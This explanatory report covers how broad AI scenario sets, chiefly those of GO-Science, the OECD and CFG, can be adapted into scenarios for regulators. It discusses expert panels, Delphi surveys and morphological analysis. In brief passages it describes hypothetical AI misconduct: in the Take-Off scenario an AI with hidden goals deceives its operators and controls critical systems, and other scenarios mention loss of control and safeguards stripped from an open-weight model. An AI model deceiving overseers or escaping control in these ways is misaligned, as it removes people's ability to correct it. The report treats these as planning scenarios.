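# Turning broad scenarios about advanced AI into scenarios for national regulation

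## What scenarios are and why AI regulators use them

A scenario is a coherent account of one plausible future. Planners use scenarios to test their plans, not to predict what will happen. Governments and research institutes have published sets of scenarios about artificial intelligence (AI), mostly looking ahead to around 2030. These are particularly useful to regulators because a rule on AI can take years to draft and pass, and must then work on systems that did not exist when drafting began.

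*Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025), a review of 59 computing papers, describes a scenario as a possible future situation that traces back to current events, trends and policies. A reader should be able to follow the steps from today to that future and object to any one of them.

A scenario describes how a possible future came about, without claiming that it will happen or that it should. A scenario about clerical work, for example, would describe how employers, unions and software suppliers came to act as they did and where the clerks ended up. People often confuse scenarios with forecasts, targets and worst cases. A forecast states what will happen, ideally with a probability so that anyone can score it later, such as a 30% chance that AI will do a tenth of today's clerical work by 2030. A target is an outcome somebody wants and means to reach, such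 as every displaced clerk back in work within six months. A worst case is one outcome an analyst picks for its severity, usually to size a safety margin. A set of scenarios can include a very bad future, but a regulator who prepares only for that one is doing worst-case planning.

### Predictive, exploratory and normative scenarios

*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson and colleagues, 2006) sorts scenarios by what the user needs to know. Predictive scenarios address what will happen, exploratory ones what can happen, and normative ones how to reach a given target.

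*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's story of very rapid AI progress, is the best-known predictive scenario in AI. People treat the story as a forecast and check its accuracy. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares its projections with internal data from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and finds that the length of tasks AI agents could reliably complete there grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the story implies.

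That kind of check doesn't suit an exploratory set of scenarios. The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers and officials on scientific evidence, wrote five contrasting futures for *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) without estimating how likely each one was, so faster AI progress wouldn't prove the scenario with slower progress wrong.

The Expert Group on AI Futures at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, provides an example of a normative exercise. According to an OECD meeting record (2024), its members first set out desirable and undesirable futures, then looked for trajectories towards the good ones and actions that would steer away from the bad ones.

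One study can mix these types, as Börjeson and colleagues acknowledge. A regulator mostly needs exploratory scenarios, because it has to deal with whatever technology arrives, but it also faces normative questions when it asks what its rule is for. Exploratory scenarios are not neutral either. Barnett and colleagues cite earlier work that calls scenarios "always selective and political". The GO-Science set is a mild example, since GO-Science chose to centre it on technology and politics and warns users that they may need to add other effects, such as loneliness or job quality, themselves.

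### Shell and the origin of the method

Military planners and policy analysts were already using scenarios in the 1950s. The corporate method that governments later borrowed comes largely from the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. Shell's 1965 planning system covered six years and assumed that existing trends would continue. In 1971 the company began to try scenarios instead, and Pierre Wack and Edward Newland developed the practice there. In September 1972 the planners showed top management several scenarios in which oil supplies were disrupted around 1975. The disruption came in the autumn of 1973. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, says the exercise prepared Shell for the crisis, though not for its timing. He had run the department, so this is an insider's account of a single company. According to a later history in Harvard Business Review (2013), scenario planning at Shell was never really about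 prediction.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

Shell's managers regularly decided whether to put $5 million or $50 million into exploratory drilling without knowing what they would find. They could judge the risk using geological theory, surveys and comparisons with similar rock structures, and they could spread their money over many wells. According to Wack, the early scenarios gave them no comparable basis for judging what oil-producing governments would do.

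Under risk, people can estimate the probabilities of different outcomes, whereas under deep uncertainty they cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the range of possible outcomes. Suppose a rule would cause a loss *L*₁ in one future, *L*₂ in another, and so on, and that these futures have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on. Under risk, a regulator can calculate the expected loss, *p*₁*L*₁ + *p*₂*L*₂ + …, for each candidate rule and choose the rule with the smallest. Under deep uncertainty, the regulator cannot do this because nobody can supply the probabilities. It can still use scenarios as the possible futures, consider how badly each rule would do in each one, and look for a rule that performs tolerably in all of them.

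GO-Science goes further and says that uncertainty, unlike risk, cannot be resolved by collecting more data. That seems too strong for AI, where new measurements arrive every month and rule out some possibilities. The bigger problem is that they arrive after the regulator has had to commit to a decision, and that experts interpret them differently.

### The AI terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. GO-Science rates AI capability by these systems alone, but it also considers cheaper and more specialised models behind the frontier when assessing adoption. Many regulators will encounter the cheaper models more often than frontier systems.

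A modern AI model stores what it has learned in a very large collection of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers gradually as the model processes data, so that it gets better at its objective (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, 2026). *Training compute* is the total number of calculations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For frontier models, it has more than quadrupled every year since 2010. Lawmakers find the measure attractive because a developer can estimate it before the model exists. Running a finished model takes further computing power, known as inference compute, which a legal threshold on training compute does not count.

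An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, or weights, are public, so anyone with the hardware can run or modify it. Publishing the weights cannot be undone. *The future of AI*, published in 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, includes a story in which a research collective strips the safeguards from an open-weight model and uncensored copies spread online. Governments then ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but the ban does not remove the copies already in circulation.

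An AI system's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times people on a large suite of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In the simplest version, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon considerably. If β = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A 50% horizon of twelve hours means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person twelve hours. It does not mean that the model runs for twelve hours,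 or that it could take over a day and a half of somebody's job.

Doublings of the time horizon don't all represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. So going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold jumps, which means some of the early growth in the famous chart comes from using human time as the scale.

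### What AI can do in late 2026

On checkable work, such as coding, the best AI systems now handle tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts this time horizon at up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months. Large teams of AI agents can take on much larger projects. In an experiment by the developer Anthropic, described in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, the model Fable 5.2 coordinated over 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a working laptop operating system. AI systems do less well on work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot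 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, with success ranging from 79% at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing some kinds of code.

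These conflicting figures already create a problem for regulators. METR's tasks give a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours, while OpenAI's own research work suggests one closer to three. Naam takes the gap as evidence that the benchmarks mislead, because tasks that a computer can grade are tidier than real work. But OpenAI's success rate also doubled in seven months, so the lower figure doesn't mean that progress has stalled.

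People disagree even more about what comes next. The Mother Jones article *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there is very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models help with it. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, a runaway process in which AI improves AI. A sceptic of such explosions objected that the METR study leaves out too much, and Anthropic did redact the most important evidence. If official bodies averaged such opinions into a probability, it would not be obvious what that probability meant.

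### From a broad story to a regulator's decision

The rest of this report refers most often to three sets of scenarios. GO-Science published five in June 2026, built from six major uncertainties about AI, as a shared baseline for the whole UK government. Hobbs and colleagues wrote four for the OECD in February 2026, ranging from stalled to accelerating progress, and assigned them no probabilities. CFG's five from 2025 differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how concentrated control of it is.

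Each is a broad scenario set, a group of contrasting scenarios about AI as a whole, written for use across many policy areas. GO-Science calls its scenarios "deliberately broad" and encourages policy teams to develop versions for their sectors by asking, "if the world looked like this, what would it mean for my area?" This produces policy-specific scenarios, which are rewritten around one authority's duties, sector or proposed rule.

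Broad scenarios need rewriting for regulators because they can leave out the details a regulatory decision depends on. Suppose a medical-devices regulator is deciding whether a manufacturer must seek fresh approval every time it updates the AI in a product that reads scans. The regulator consults Slow Burn, the GO-Science scenario in which AI progress slows, public opposition deters some uses of AI in healthcare, and few health workers lose their jobs. One official could reasonably conclude that updates will be rare, so the agency can approve each of them, while another could conclude that slow-moving, familiar systems need less checking, so the agency can drop the requirement. To choose between them, the agency would need information that Slow Burn was not meant to provide: how many updates arrive in a year, how often an update makes results worse for some group of patients, whether a radiologist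 still looks at the scan, and how many assessors the agency employs.

Another problem is that legal constraints partly explain the limited use of AI in Slow Burn. For the devices regulator, some of those constraints are its own rules, perhaps including the one under review. GO-Science leaves out new UK government action so that departments can test their policies against the scenarios, but someone still has to work out which existing constraints the regulator controls.

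Shell had much the same difficulty. In an early French trial, the planners combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the liberalisation of the French oil market, into four scenarios that pointed to obvious and conflicting strategies. Top management could not act on the first company-wide set either. Wack sums up managers' usual reaction to such scenarios as "So what!" His team responded by studying the oil producers, consumers and companies one by one, asking what each would want and do. Even the improved scenarios of 1972 had less effect than the planners had hoped, and no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were really acting on them in the months that followed. Wack decided he had to start from how managers already saw the world. A regulator's officials see the world through their statutory duties, caseloads and past enforcement, and a broad AI scenario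 addresses very little of this.

The method for getting from one to the other has six steps:

1. Consult experts and the people whom the rule would affect, and gather their judgements about what could happen.
2. Identify the critical uncertainties, the factors that matter greatly to the future of AI and whose outcome is highly uncertain, and reduce their many combinations to a few scenarios. Morphological analysis does this by listing every combination of outcomes and removing those that do not fit together.
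3. Add numbers, such as time horizons, costs or rates of adoption, so that two readers of a scenario picture the same world.
4. Adapt the scenarios to one policy area. The adapted version should normally remain a policy-free baseline, a scenario that leaves out new action by the government using it.
5. Stress-test the proposed rule, which means checking how it would perform in each scenario and where it would fail.
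6. Keep the scenarios in use by watching signposts, observable measures that show which scenario the world is moving towards, and revise them as AI changes.

The third and fifth steps change most when the most important quantities are disputed or unknown. Analysts then rely more on regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a scenario than the best policy available for that scenario, and on triggers, which are the signpost levels at which officials have agreed in advance to change or review the rule.

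## Choosing participants and gathering their judgements

The method starts with deciding whom to ask. The medical-devices regulator knows how many assessors it has, but other people know most of what it needs to learn about AI updates. Manufacturers know their release plans, radiologists know what happens on a busy afternoon, and patients may be the first to notice a bad update.

Organisers need different things from participants as the work goes on. At the start, they want people to name uncertainties that nobody on the team has thought of, so a wide mix of participants helps. Judging whether a candidate scenario is plausible takes more technical knowledge. Later, the organisers need careful readers who will tell them what is wrong with a draft. People who work in the affected sector are most obviously useful near the end, when the team adapts a scenario to a particular rule, but if they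 join only then, the team may already have left out the uncertainty that worries them most.

Comments on drafts can change a set of scenarios considerably. After peer review, the Government Office for Science stopped treating job losses as part of AI adoption in its 2026 scenarios and made them a separate uncertainty. Users can now consider a country where almost everyone uses AI and few people lose their jobs. In its first Arms Race draft, CFG assumed that state-backed competition over AI would lead to acute conflict. Reviewers suggested that governments might act with more restraint and settle into a long standoff, so CFG wrote both endings.

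### Three expert panels

For its first set of scenarios, written in 2023, GO-Science consulted over 70 experts from industry, academia and policy-making, who also advised on a companion paper about the risks of frontier AI. Experts discussed the uncertainties in workshops and later voted for five scenarios from a shortlist of 13. The work had to be ready for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and GO-Science acknowledges in *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) that it may have missed some evidence and perspectives because of the hurry. For the 2026 set, produced with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, GO-Science drew on 13 departments and public bodies and on outside peer reviewers. This involved the officials who would later use the scenarios, but it also meant that many contributors worked for the same government.

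CFG asked fewer people for more of their time. It began inviting experts from academia, civil society and government in July 2024 and ended up with 20. It deliberately excluded anyone with a direct industry affiliation. The experts saw a first draft in September and joined feedback sessions in November, and some sent further comments until April 2025. CFG combined open discussion with questions for specialists, such as asking biosecurity experts about using advanced AI to develop biological weapons.

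Members of the OECD expert group helped compile 131 items for governments to consider (43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 solutions). In a questionnaire that began in August 2023, they scored each item from 0 to 10 for importance and again for actionability, meaning how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve if the political will existed. That made 262 scores per person, and some members thought the survey was too long for a wider audience.

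OECD staff also calculated the variance of each item's scores, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Variance shows disagreement that an average can hide. Suppose all ten members give one item a 6, while five give another item a 2 and five give it a 10. Both items average 6, but the first has a variance of 0 and the second has a variance of 16. Scenario writers should be more interested in the second item, since the split suggests two different pictures of the future.

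The staff then sketched desirable and undesirable futures from the most important fifth of the items, keeping only those in the top half for actionability. This selection suits a list of policies better than a set of scenarios, because it drops problems that experts consider very important but nearly impossible to fix, and a regulator may well have to live with some of those. The importance score also combined the size of an impact with its probability, so an unlikely catastrophe and a near-certain nuisance could receive the same score.

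The three panels are hard to compare by headcount because someone who attended one workshop counts the same as someone who commented on drafts over several months. The panels also overlap. Hamish Hobbs and Dexter Docherty, the first two names on the OECD's 2026 scenarios, commented on CFG's set, as did Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*. If several of these sets include a story of runaway AI progress, a regulator shouldn't count them as independent opinions.

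### The Delphi method

Organisers who want group judgements without a group discussion often use the Delphi method, an anonymous survey in several rounds. It usually runs like this:

1. The organisers recruit a panel of experts, who don't know who else is on it, and send them all the same questions.
2. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons.
3. The organisers summarise the answers, typically as a median and a spread, and send the summary back with the main arguments.
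4. The experts answer again, changing their answers if the arguments have persuaded them.
5. The organisers repeat this until the answers settle down, then report the result.

Anonymity lets a junior official disagree with a famous scientist, and lets the scientist back down without embarrassment. CFG adopted the repeated rounds but also had its experts debate online, so they had less of that protection.

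Delphi is a problem for scenario work because it makes panellists' answers converge. Suppose 20 panellists estimate how many firms will let AI agents spend money without human approval by 2030. Seventeen say between 10% and 30%, and three say 80%. In the next round the three come down to 40%. They may have found a mistake in their reasoning, in which case the panel has learned something, or they may have tired of being the odd ones out, in which case the organisers have lost a possible future that was worth testing a rule against. The median barely moves either way. Organisers can avoid losing such futures by keeping the first-round answers and asking the outliers to write down how theirs would come about.

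A variant called the Policy Delphi avoids much of the problem because its organisers look for disagreement. Murray Turoff proposed it in 1970 for policy questions that have no single correct answer. The organisers choose a mixed panel and ask separately how likely, desirable, feasible or important something is. They succeed if they can set out the competing positions and the assumptions behind each. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, argue that this suits AI better than the traditional version because AI develops quickly and unpredictably. That seems right for exploratory scenarios, which don't need a single best guess.

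### European experts on AI governance

Ojanen and colleagues ran a two-round Policy Delphi on European AI governance in 2024. After testing their questions at a roundtable in Brussels, they invited 203 people from academia, think tanks, industry and the EU institutions. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second. Twelve people answered both, so 29 took part in total. The first questionnaire had 18 items, including eight statements about the future that panellists rated for probability and desirability on five-point scales. The second had 12 items and focused more on policy choices.

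The experts agreed most about enforcement. When asked what would keep the EU's AI Act up to date, 84% rated sufficient resources for the European AI Office and national authorities important. Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision before they have to comply fully with the law, came last of six options, even though the EU increasingly relies on them. 80% said EU policy should not continue to rely on industry self-regulation, and 81% thought it likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years.

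The panel's hopes often differed widely from its expectations. Strong global AI governance by the end of the decade appealed to 86% of respondents, but only 28% thought it likely. If the researchers had asked only about support, a scenario writer could easily have mistaken the answers for a forecast.

The panel split on other questions. About a third of the experts thought the AI Act's risk-based approach would prove future-proof, about a quarter thought it wouldn't, and the rest were in between. 58% said the EU should directly regulate chips and computing power, and 21% said it shouldn't. Respondents also disagreed about whether other countries would adopt EU-style rules. Panellists gave similar ratings of how risky AI is, but their written comments showed that some were thinking of harms in the next few years and others of humanity's long-term survival. A regulator who looked only at the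 ratings would think these two groups agreed, even though they would want quite different scenarios.

Ojanen and colleagues measured consensus by adding up the shares of the panel that chose neighbouring answers, such as "neutral" and "unlikely". They counted more than 60% as low consensus, more than 70% as medium and more than 80% as high. If people answered at random, two neighbouring answers out of five would already get about 40%. The study reports low consensus that global governance is "neutral to unlikely", even though more than a quarter of the panel thought it likely.

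The researchers also departed from normal Delphi practice by not showing the panel the full first-round results and by letting new people join in the second round to widen the range of views. As a result, nobody formally reconsidered an earlier answer, and the exercise was closer to two linked surveys than to a strict Delphi. It still showed where informed people disagree and why, which is what a regulator would want from it.

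### What lay people add

GO-Science also discussed its first set of scenarios with members of the public. The research company Thinks brought together 32 people in three locations, and each person attended two workshops. Facilitators asked them to weigh up safety, capability, use and constraints both before and after taking them through the five scenarios. Participants agreed that safety came first and were willing to accept less capable AI to get it. They regarded AI Disrupts the Workforce, in which automation causes a public backlash, as inevitable. They liked AI Disappoints best but were divided on whether it was realistic.

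In AI Disrupts the Workforce, businesses benefit from automation, and participants also asked how an economy could grow if "a nation of unemployed people" had no money to spend, a question that an expert might skip. Transformation Economy, in GO-Science's 2026 set, includes a very similar problem, with displaced workers spending less and demand becoming unstable. It is unclear whether the workshops prompted its inclusion.

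Thirty-two people cannot represent the British public, and GO-Science says the exercise was smaller and faster than it should have been. Participants also found risks easier to imagine than benefits, but this is only weak evidence of public pessimism because GO-Science had deliberately left out mostly favourable futures. Still, participants voiced more concern than excitement before they had seen any scenario, so not all of their pessimism came from the scenarios. A regulator can use such workshops to learn what people would tolerate and whom they would blame, but shouldn't use them to predict how fast AI will improve.

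Lay people can react to scenarios or write their own. For *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) recruited 52 news consumers, 52 content creators and 52 technology developers across the EU through an online panel. Each wrote a story of about 300 words showing how generative AI, which produces text, images or video, could harm the news environment within five years. They dropped 20 stories that were off topic and 17 that showed signs of AI authorship, leaving 119.

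All three groups wrote about job losses, misinformation, inaccurate news and political polarisation. Harm to people's well-being, such as addiction or depression after online harassment, came up mostly among news consumers, while content creators concentrated on the quality of journalism. Only technology developers wrote about losing control of AI. Kieslich and colleagues conclude that impact assessments need a mix of perspectives. Their results support this, but the study's design somewhat exaggerates the differences between groups. Early testers had struggled to imagine unfamiliar characters, so participants in the main study had to choose a main character from their own group. Someone writing about a news reader will naturally write about how that reader feels. The participants were also mostly white and well educated, with average ages between 30 and 35, so the study probably missed many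 other concerns.

In a follow-up, *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) gave lay people stories written with GPT-4 and asked who should do what to prevent the harm. The researchers preferred AI-written stories because each could isolate one harm, whereas people tend to combine several. After merging duplicates, they had 228 pairs of an actor and an action, such as schools promoting healthy use of generative AI. A second group of lay people rated how much they agreed with each pair and how urgent it was. The researchers used a language model to condense the results into one-page fact sheets for policymakers.

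This gives officials something they can use quickly, but the experts kept a good deal of control. Before the survey, a policy specialist on the team replaced three of the ten highest-scoring harms with others that seemed easier to address through policy. Afterwards, the team removed suggestions that were not policies, such as families stepping in when a relative becomes addicted. These choices are reasonable for a fact sheet but riskier for scenarios, because a regulator has to plan for a future that includes harms policy can't easily address. A simpler way to see where lay people and experts differ is to ask both about the same topic, as the OECD (2025) did by running an expert survey and a public consultation on thresholds for advanced AI.

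### Who turns up and who stays away

The choice of participants partly determines the result. Ojanen and colleagues had only two people from industry among the 22 in their first round and one among the 19 in their second, and they acknowledge that this may have produced more faith in formal regulation. The 80% vote against self-regulation is therefore less informative than it looks. The finding about enforcement is probably more reliable, since companies also want to know how authorities will apply the law.

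Time also limits who takes part. Some of the experts CFG most wanted could not fit its sessions into their schedules, and a few who had agreed to help could not finish the process. Only about one in nine of the people Ojanen and colleagues invited answered their first questionnaire. People whose employers pay them to think about AI policy can spare several afternoons, but a radiologist or the owner of a small software company usually can't. Kieslich and colleagues paid each writer £11, with a £2 bonus for the best tenth of the stories. A regulator that wants to hear from busy people may have to pay them too, or ask them fewer questions.

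Even a well-chosen panel can favour familiar ideas. Some members of the OECD group suspected that people had given high scores to things they already knew about, which might explain why AI safety scored well and why risks scored somewhat higher than benefits. They suggested giving people a few visions of the future to react to. This helps people think beyond the familiar, but it also steers them, as GO-Science's workshops showed.

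### Whether to invite industry

CFG excluded people with direct industry ties to keep its scenarios independent of commercial interests, and there is a good case for this. AI companies stand to gain or lose a great deal depending on what officials believe will happen. Ojanen and colleagues argue that leading companies often use talk of an AI race to limit regulatory oversight, and that their executives push particular timelines for the technology. Outsiders find it hard to dispute a developer's claims, because the developer can always appeal to an unreleased model that nobody else has seen. An anonymous survey stops panellists from deferring to the developer's reputation, but it also stops them from discounting a claim because of who is making it.

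The reason to invite companies is that they have information nobody else has. Only OpenAI could have supplied the success rates from its own research work, which make AI look less capable than METR's tests do. Ordinary businesses have such information too. For example, a manufacturer of scan-reading software knows how many updates it released last year and how many it had to withdraw.

Excluding industry also works less well than it sounds. CFG's panel still included someone who had learned to think about AI inside a leading developer, because Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI. Such a rule does exclude current industry knowledge, as well as the companies that buy AI and would have to comply with most sectoral rules.

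It is probably better to let companies supply evidence but not help decide which futures to include. The devices regulator could ask manufacturers in writing for their update and failure rates, publish the answers where it can, and leave the choice of scenarios to people with no commercial interest in the outcome. GO-Science and the OECD did not separate these roles. GO-Science's experts included people from industry, and experts voted on its final five scenarios. One of the OECD group's three co-chairs was a fellow at the technology company IBM. This doesn't show that either set of scenarios is biased, but a sceptical reader might ask how much industry influenced them.

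### Whether taking part leads to use

There is little evidence that people act on scenarios they helped to make, though organisers often use this claim to justify the effort. *Co-Creating the Future with AI* (Persson, Amann and colleagues) describes a workshop with ten managers of a municipal energy and environmental company in the Swedish city of Borås. The managers worked in two groups to choose one outcome for each of seven themes in the future of recycling. A facilitator entered their choices into ChatGPT to draft scenarios while the managers listened to a presentation, and then everyone discussed and revised the drafts.

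Six managers answered a survey in the following weeks. They tended to agree that creating a scenario had made them feel ownership of it. Only half thought that their own scenario captured the future best, which is reassuring because people who become too attached to one scenario stop preparing for the others.

But how six people felt doesn't show what their company went on to do. The study also had no comparison group of managers who had only read somebody else's scenarios. Persson and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that decision-makers who feel no ownership are unlikely to act, but their own survey can't test it. GO-Science's experience is mild evidence against the claim. It reports that departments across government have used its 2023 scenarios to stress-test policies, and most of those officials can't have been among the 70 or so experts who helped to make them. However, using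 a scenario in an exercise doesn't mean that a department will change a rule because of it. A regulator should involve its own staff anyway, since they know the caseload, and treat any sense of ownership as a bonus.

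## Reducing many uncertainties to a few scenarios

A team that has consulted widely usually has more uncertainties than anyone can think about at once. GO-Science started with 27 for its first set of scenarios, and CFG with 25. Many scenario workshops pick the two most uncertain factors and combine them into four stories, as Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi note in *Polyscene* (2026), a paper on generating scenarios automatically. Shell's planners did the same in their French trial. Four stories are easy to remember, but the team can't vary anything else. If it picked AI capability and international cooperation, for example, it couldn't explore what happens when hospitals refuse to use very capable AI.

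Morphological analysis lets a team keep more factors, because it starts from every combination of outcomes and removes the incoherent ones. The number of combinations is the product of the number of outcomes for each factor, so it grows quickly. Five factors with two outcomes each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and six factors with five outcomes each give 5⁶ = 15,625. Nearly all the work is deciding which combinations to remove, and much of that depends on judgement.

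### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

For its 2023 scenarios, GO-Science grouped the 27 uncertainties into five: capability, ownership and access, safety, how widely people use AI, and the geopolitical context. For each, it described two extreme but plausible outcomes in 2030. On ownership and access, for instance, big technology companies control large centralised systems at one extreme, while start-ups and open-source developers run AI locally at the other. GO-Science called this an "unrealistically binary simplification" and put the detail back when it wrote the stories.

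The analysts then compared each outcome with every outcome of the other factors and removed combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent. Five factors form ten pairs, and each pair has four combinations of outcomes, so this takes 40 comparisons. Ruling out one pair of outcomes removes all eight full combinations that contain both, because the other three factors can still vary in 2³ ways. Four rejections can be enough to cut the list from 32 to 13, the number GO-Science had left.

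One mistaken assumption can therefore eliminate a quarter of the futures under consideration. For example, someone who assumed that people use AI widely only when it is safe would overlook every future in which people rush to use unsafe AI.

Experts voted on the remaining 13 scenarios to find five that were diverse and interesting. Diversity is a property of the whole set, so voting is a slightly odd way to get it. If each expert votes for the individual scenarios that seem most interesting, three similar ones can all win. Abdelwahed and colleagues list differentiation as a separate requirement because a scenario can be plausible, consistent and relevant and still add nothing to the others. Asking experts to choose between complete sets of five would probably work better.

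### The five GO-Science scenarios of 2026

The Government Office for Science kept the same basic method for its 2026 scenarios but used six uncertainties and scored each from 1 to 5. It arranged them along three trajectories for AI capability, in which progress slows (a score of 1), continues (3) or takes off (5). Scenarios on the same trajectory differ on the other five uncertainties.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
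|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are relative to what is plausible by 2030, so a capability score of 1 still means AI substantially better than the systems of mid-2026, and an adoption score of 1 still means widespread use. A high score isn't always good. A 5 for distribution means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier and anyone can afford the best AI, but a 5 for labour displacement means that AI mainly replaces workers.

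These are the scores in the headings of the GO-Science narratives. GO-Science's descriptions of the accompanying charts differ in places, with Slow Burn's security at around 5 and Augmented Growth's cooperation at around 4. An annex also gives Slow Burn a 2 for access. These discrepancies don't change the narratives, but a regulator shouldn't base an argument on a one-point difference.

Slow Burn and Open Frontier assume the same slowdown after 2028. In both, AI writes nearly all code and handles well-defined tasks about as well as a competent human assistant, but it struggles with open-ended work and sometimes needs a person to step in. In Slow Burn, a market correction pushes developers towards selling the models they already have, and defenders generally keep up with attackers. Businesses adopt AI at about the pace of electrification in the early twentieth century, and job losses mostly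 affect junior staff.

In Open Frontier, conflict restricts the supply of computing power, so businesses turn to cheaper open-weight models. Chinese systems become the default outside the US and Europe. AI can automate cyberattacks that last for weeks, and operators occasionally lose control of their AI systems altogether. Adoption is faster, closer to that of the internet, and companies in the most exposed sectors lay off junior staff and some middle managers.

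In both the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, including tasks that would take an experienced person a month or longer. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep humans involved in most of this work. About half of businesses adopt AI, and unemployment stays stable. Earlier accidents have prompted developers to make AI safer and allied countries to agree on common standards.

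In the much harsher Transformation Economy scenario, two American companies dominate the market, most businesses adopt AI at unprecedented speed, and UK unemployment reaches recession levels. Only half of the displaced workers find new jobs. The others have less to spend, which cancels out almost all of the expected economic growth, and much of the profit goes abroad.

In Take-Off, AI automates its own development and from 2029 outperforms human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. A partnership between the US government and leading companies controls the best systems, while the public uses versions about six months behind. The leading system, which acquired hidden goals during training, controls critical systems and deceives its operators, who are racing against China and dismiss warnings. The economy grows rapidly even though unemployment is above recession levels.

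The best feature of this set is that two scenarios share a trajectory, so an official can hold capability fixed and see what else matters. The medical-devices regulator could compare Augmented Growth with Transformation Economy to ask what happens to patients when radiologists stop checking scans, without also having to imagine better scan-reading software. Take-Off is the only scenario on its trajectory, so it doesn't allow this kind of comparison, which causes problems later.

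### CFG's nine yes-or-no parameters

CFG chose its 25 initial parameters by asking which could change major decisions, such as where to invest billions or whether to sign a treaty. It then kept the nine that seemed most independent of one another and defined each so that a reader can answer yes or no.

| Parameter | What "yes" means |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI agents reliably plan and complete well-defined tasks of more than five steps that are common in low- to average-paid jobs |
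| Automated AI research | AI agents can make the whole AI research process at least three times faster |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse, such as an attack causing over $100 billion in damage |
| Scalable alignment | A known method keeps AI systems to their developer's goals even when humans can no longer judge the systems' work accurately |
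| Narrow US lead over China | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Escalating US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched huge projects to gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI |
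| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, EU and China, restrict AI development above some threshold |

CFG set aside public backlash, chip shortages and several other parameters as "upstream", meaning that they matter mostly through their effects on the nine parameters it kept. It set aside job losses and rapid uptake as "downstream", because they mostly follow from those nine. That is reasonable for readers deciding on treaties and safety research, but less helpful to a sectoral regulator, whose caseload depends heavily on uptake. GO-Science treats adoption and labour displacement as uncertainties in their own right, so its scenarios are usually a better starting point for such a regulator.

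Nine yes-or-no parameters give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. Checking each one would be tedious, so CFG looked for pairs and triplets of answers that it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. Discarding a pair removes 128 combinations, and discarding a triplet removes 64. One of its rules discards every combination with "Clear front-runner = 1" and "Narrow US AI leadership margin over China = 1", unless there is a multilateral safety agreement.

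Whether this rule makes sense depends on how a narrow lead is defined. CFG's list of parameters defines it as a lead of less than a year, but its explanation of the rule defines it as a lead of at least a year. Suppose an American company is 14 months ahead of everyone else. Under the first definition, this future has a clear front-runner but no narrow American lead, so the rule keeps it. Under the second, it has both, so the rule deletes it, even though an American company with a long lead is the most obvious kind of front-runner. CFG presumably meant the first definition.

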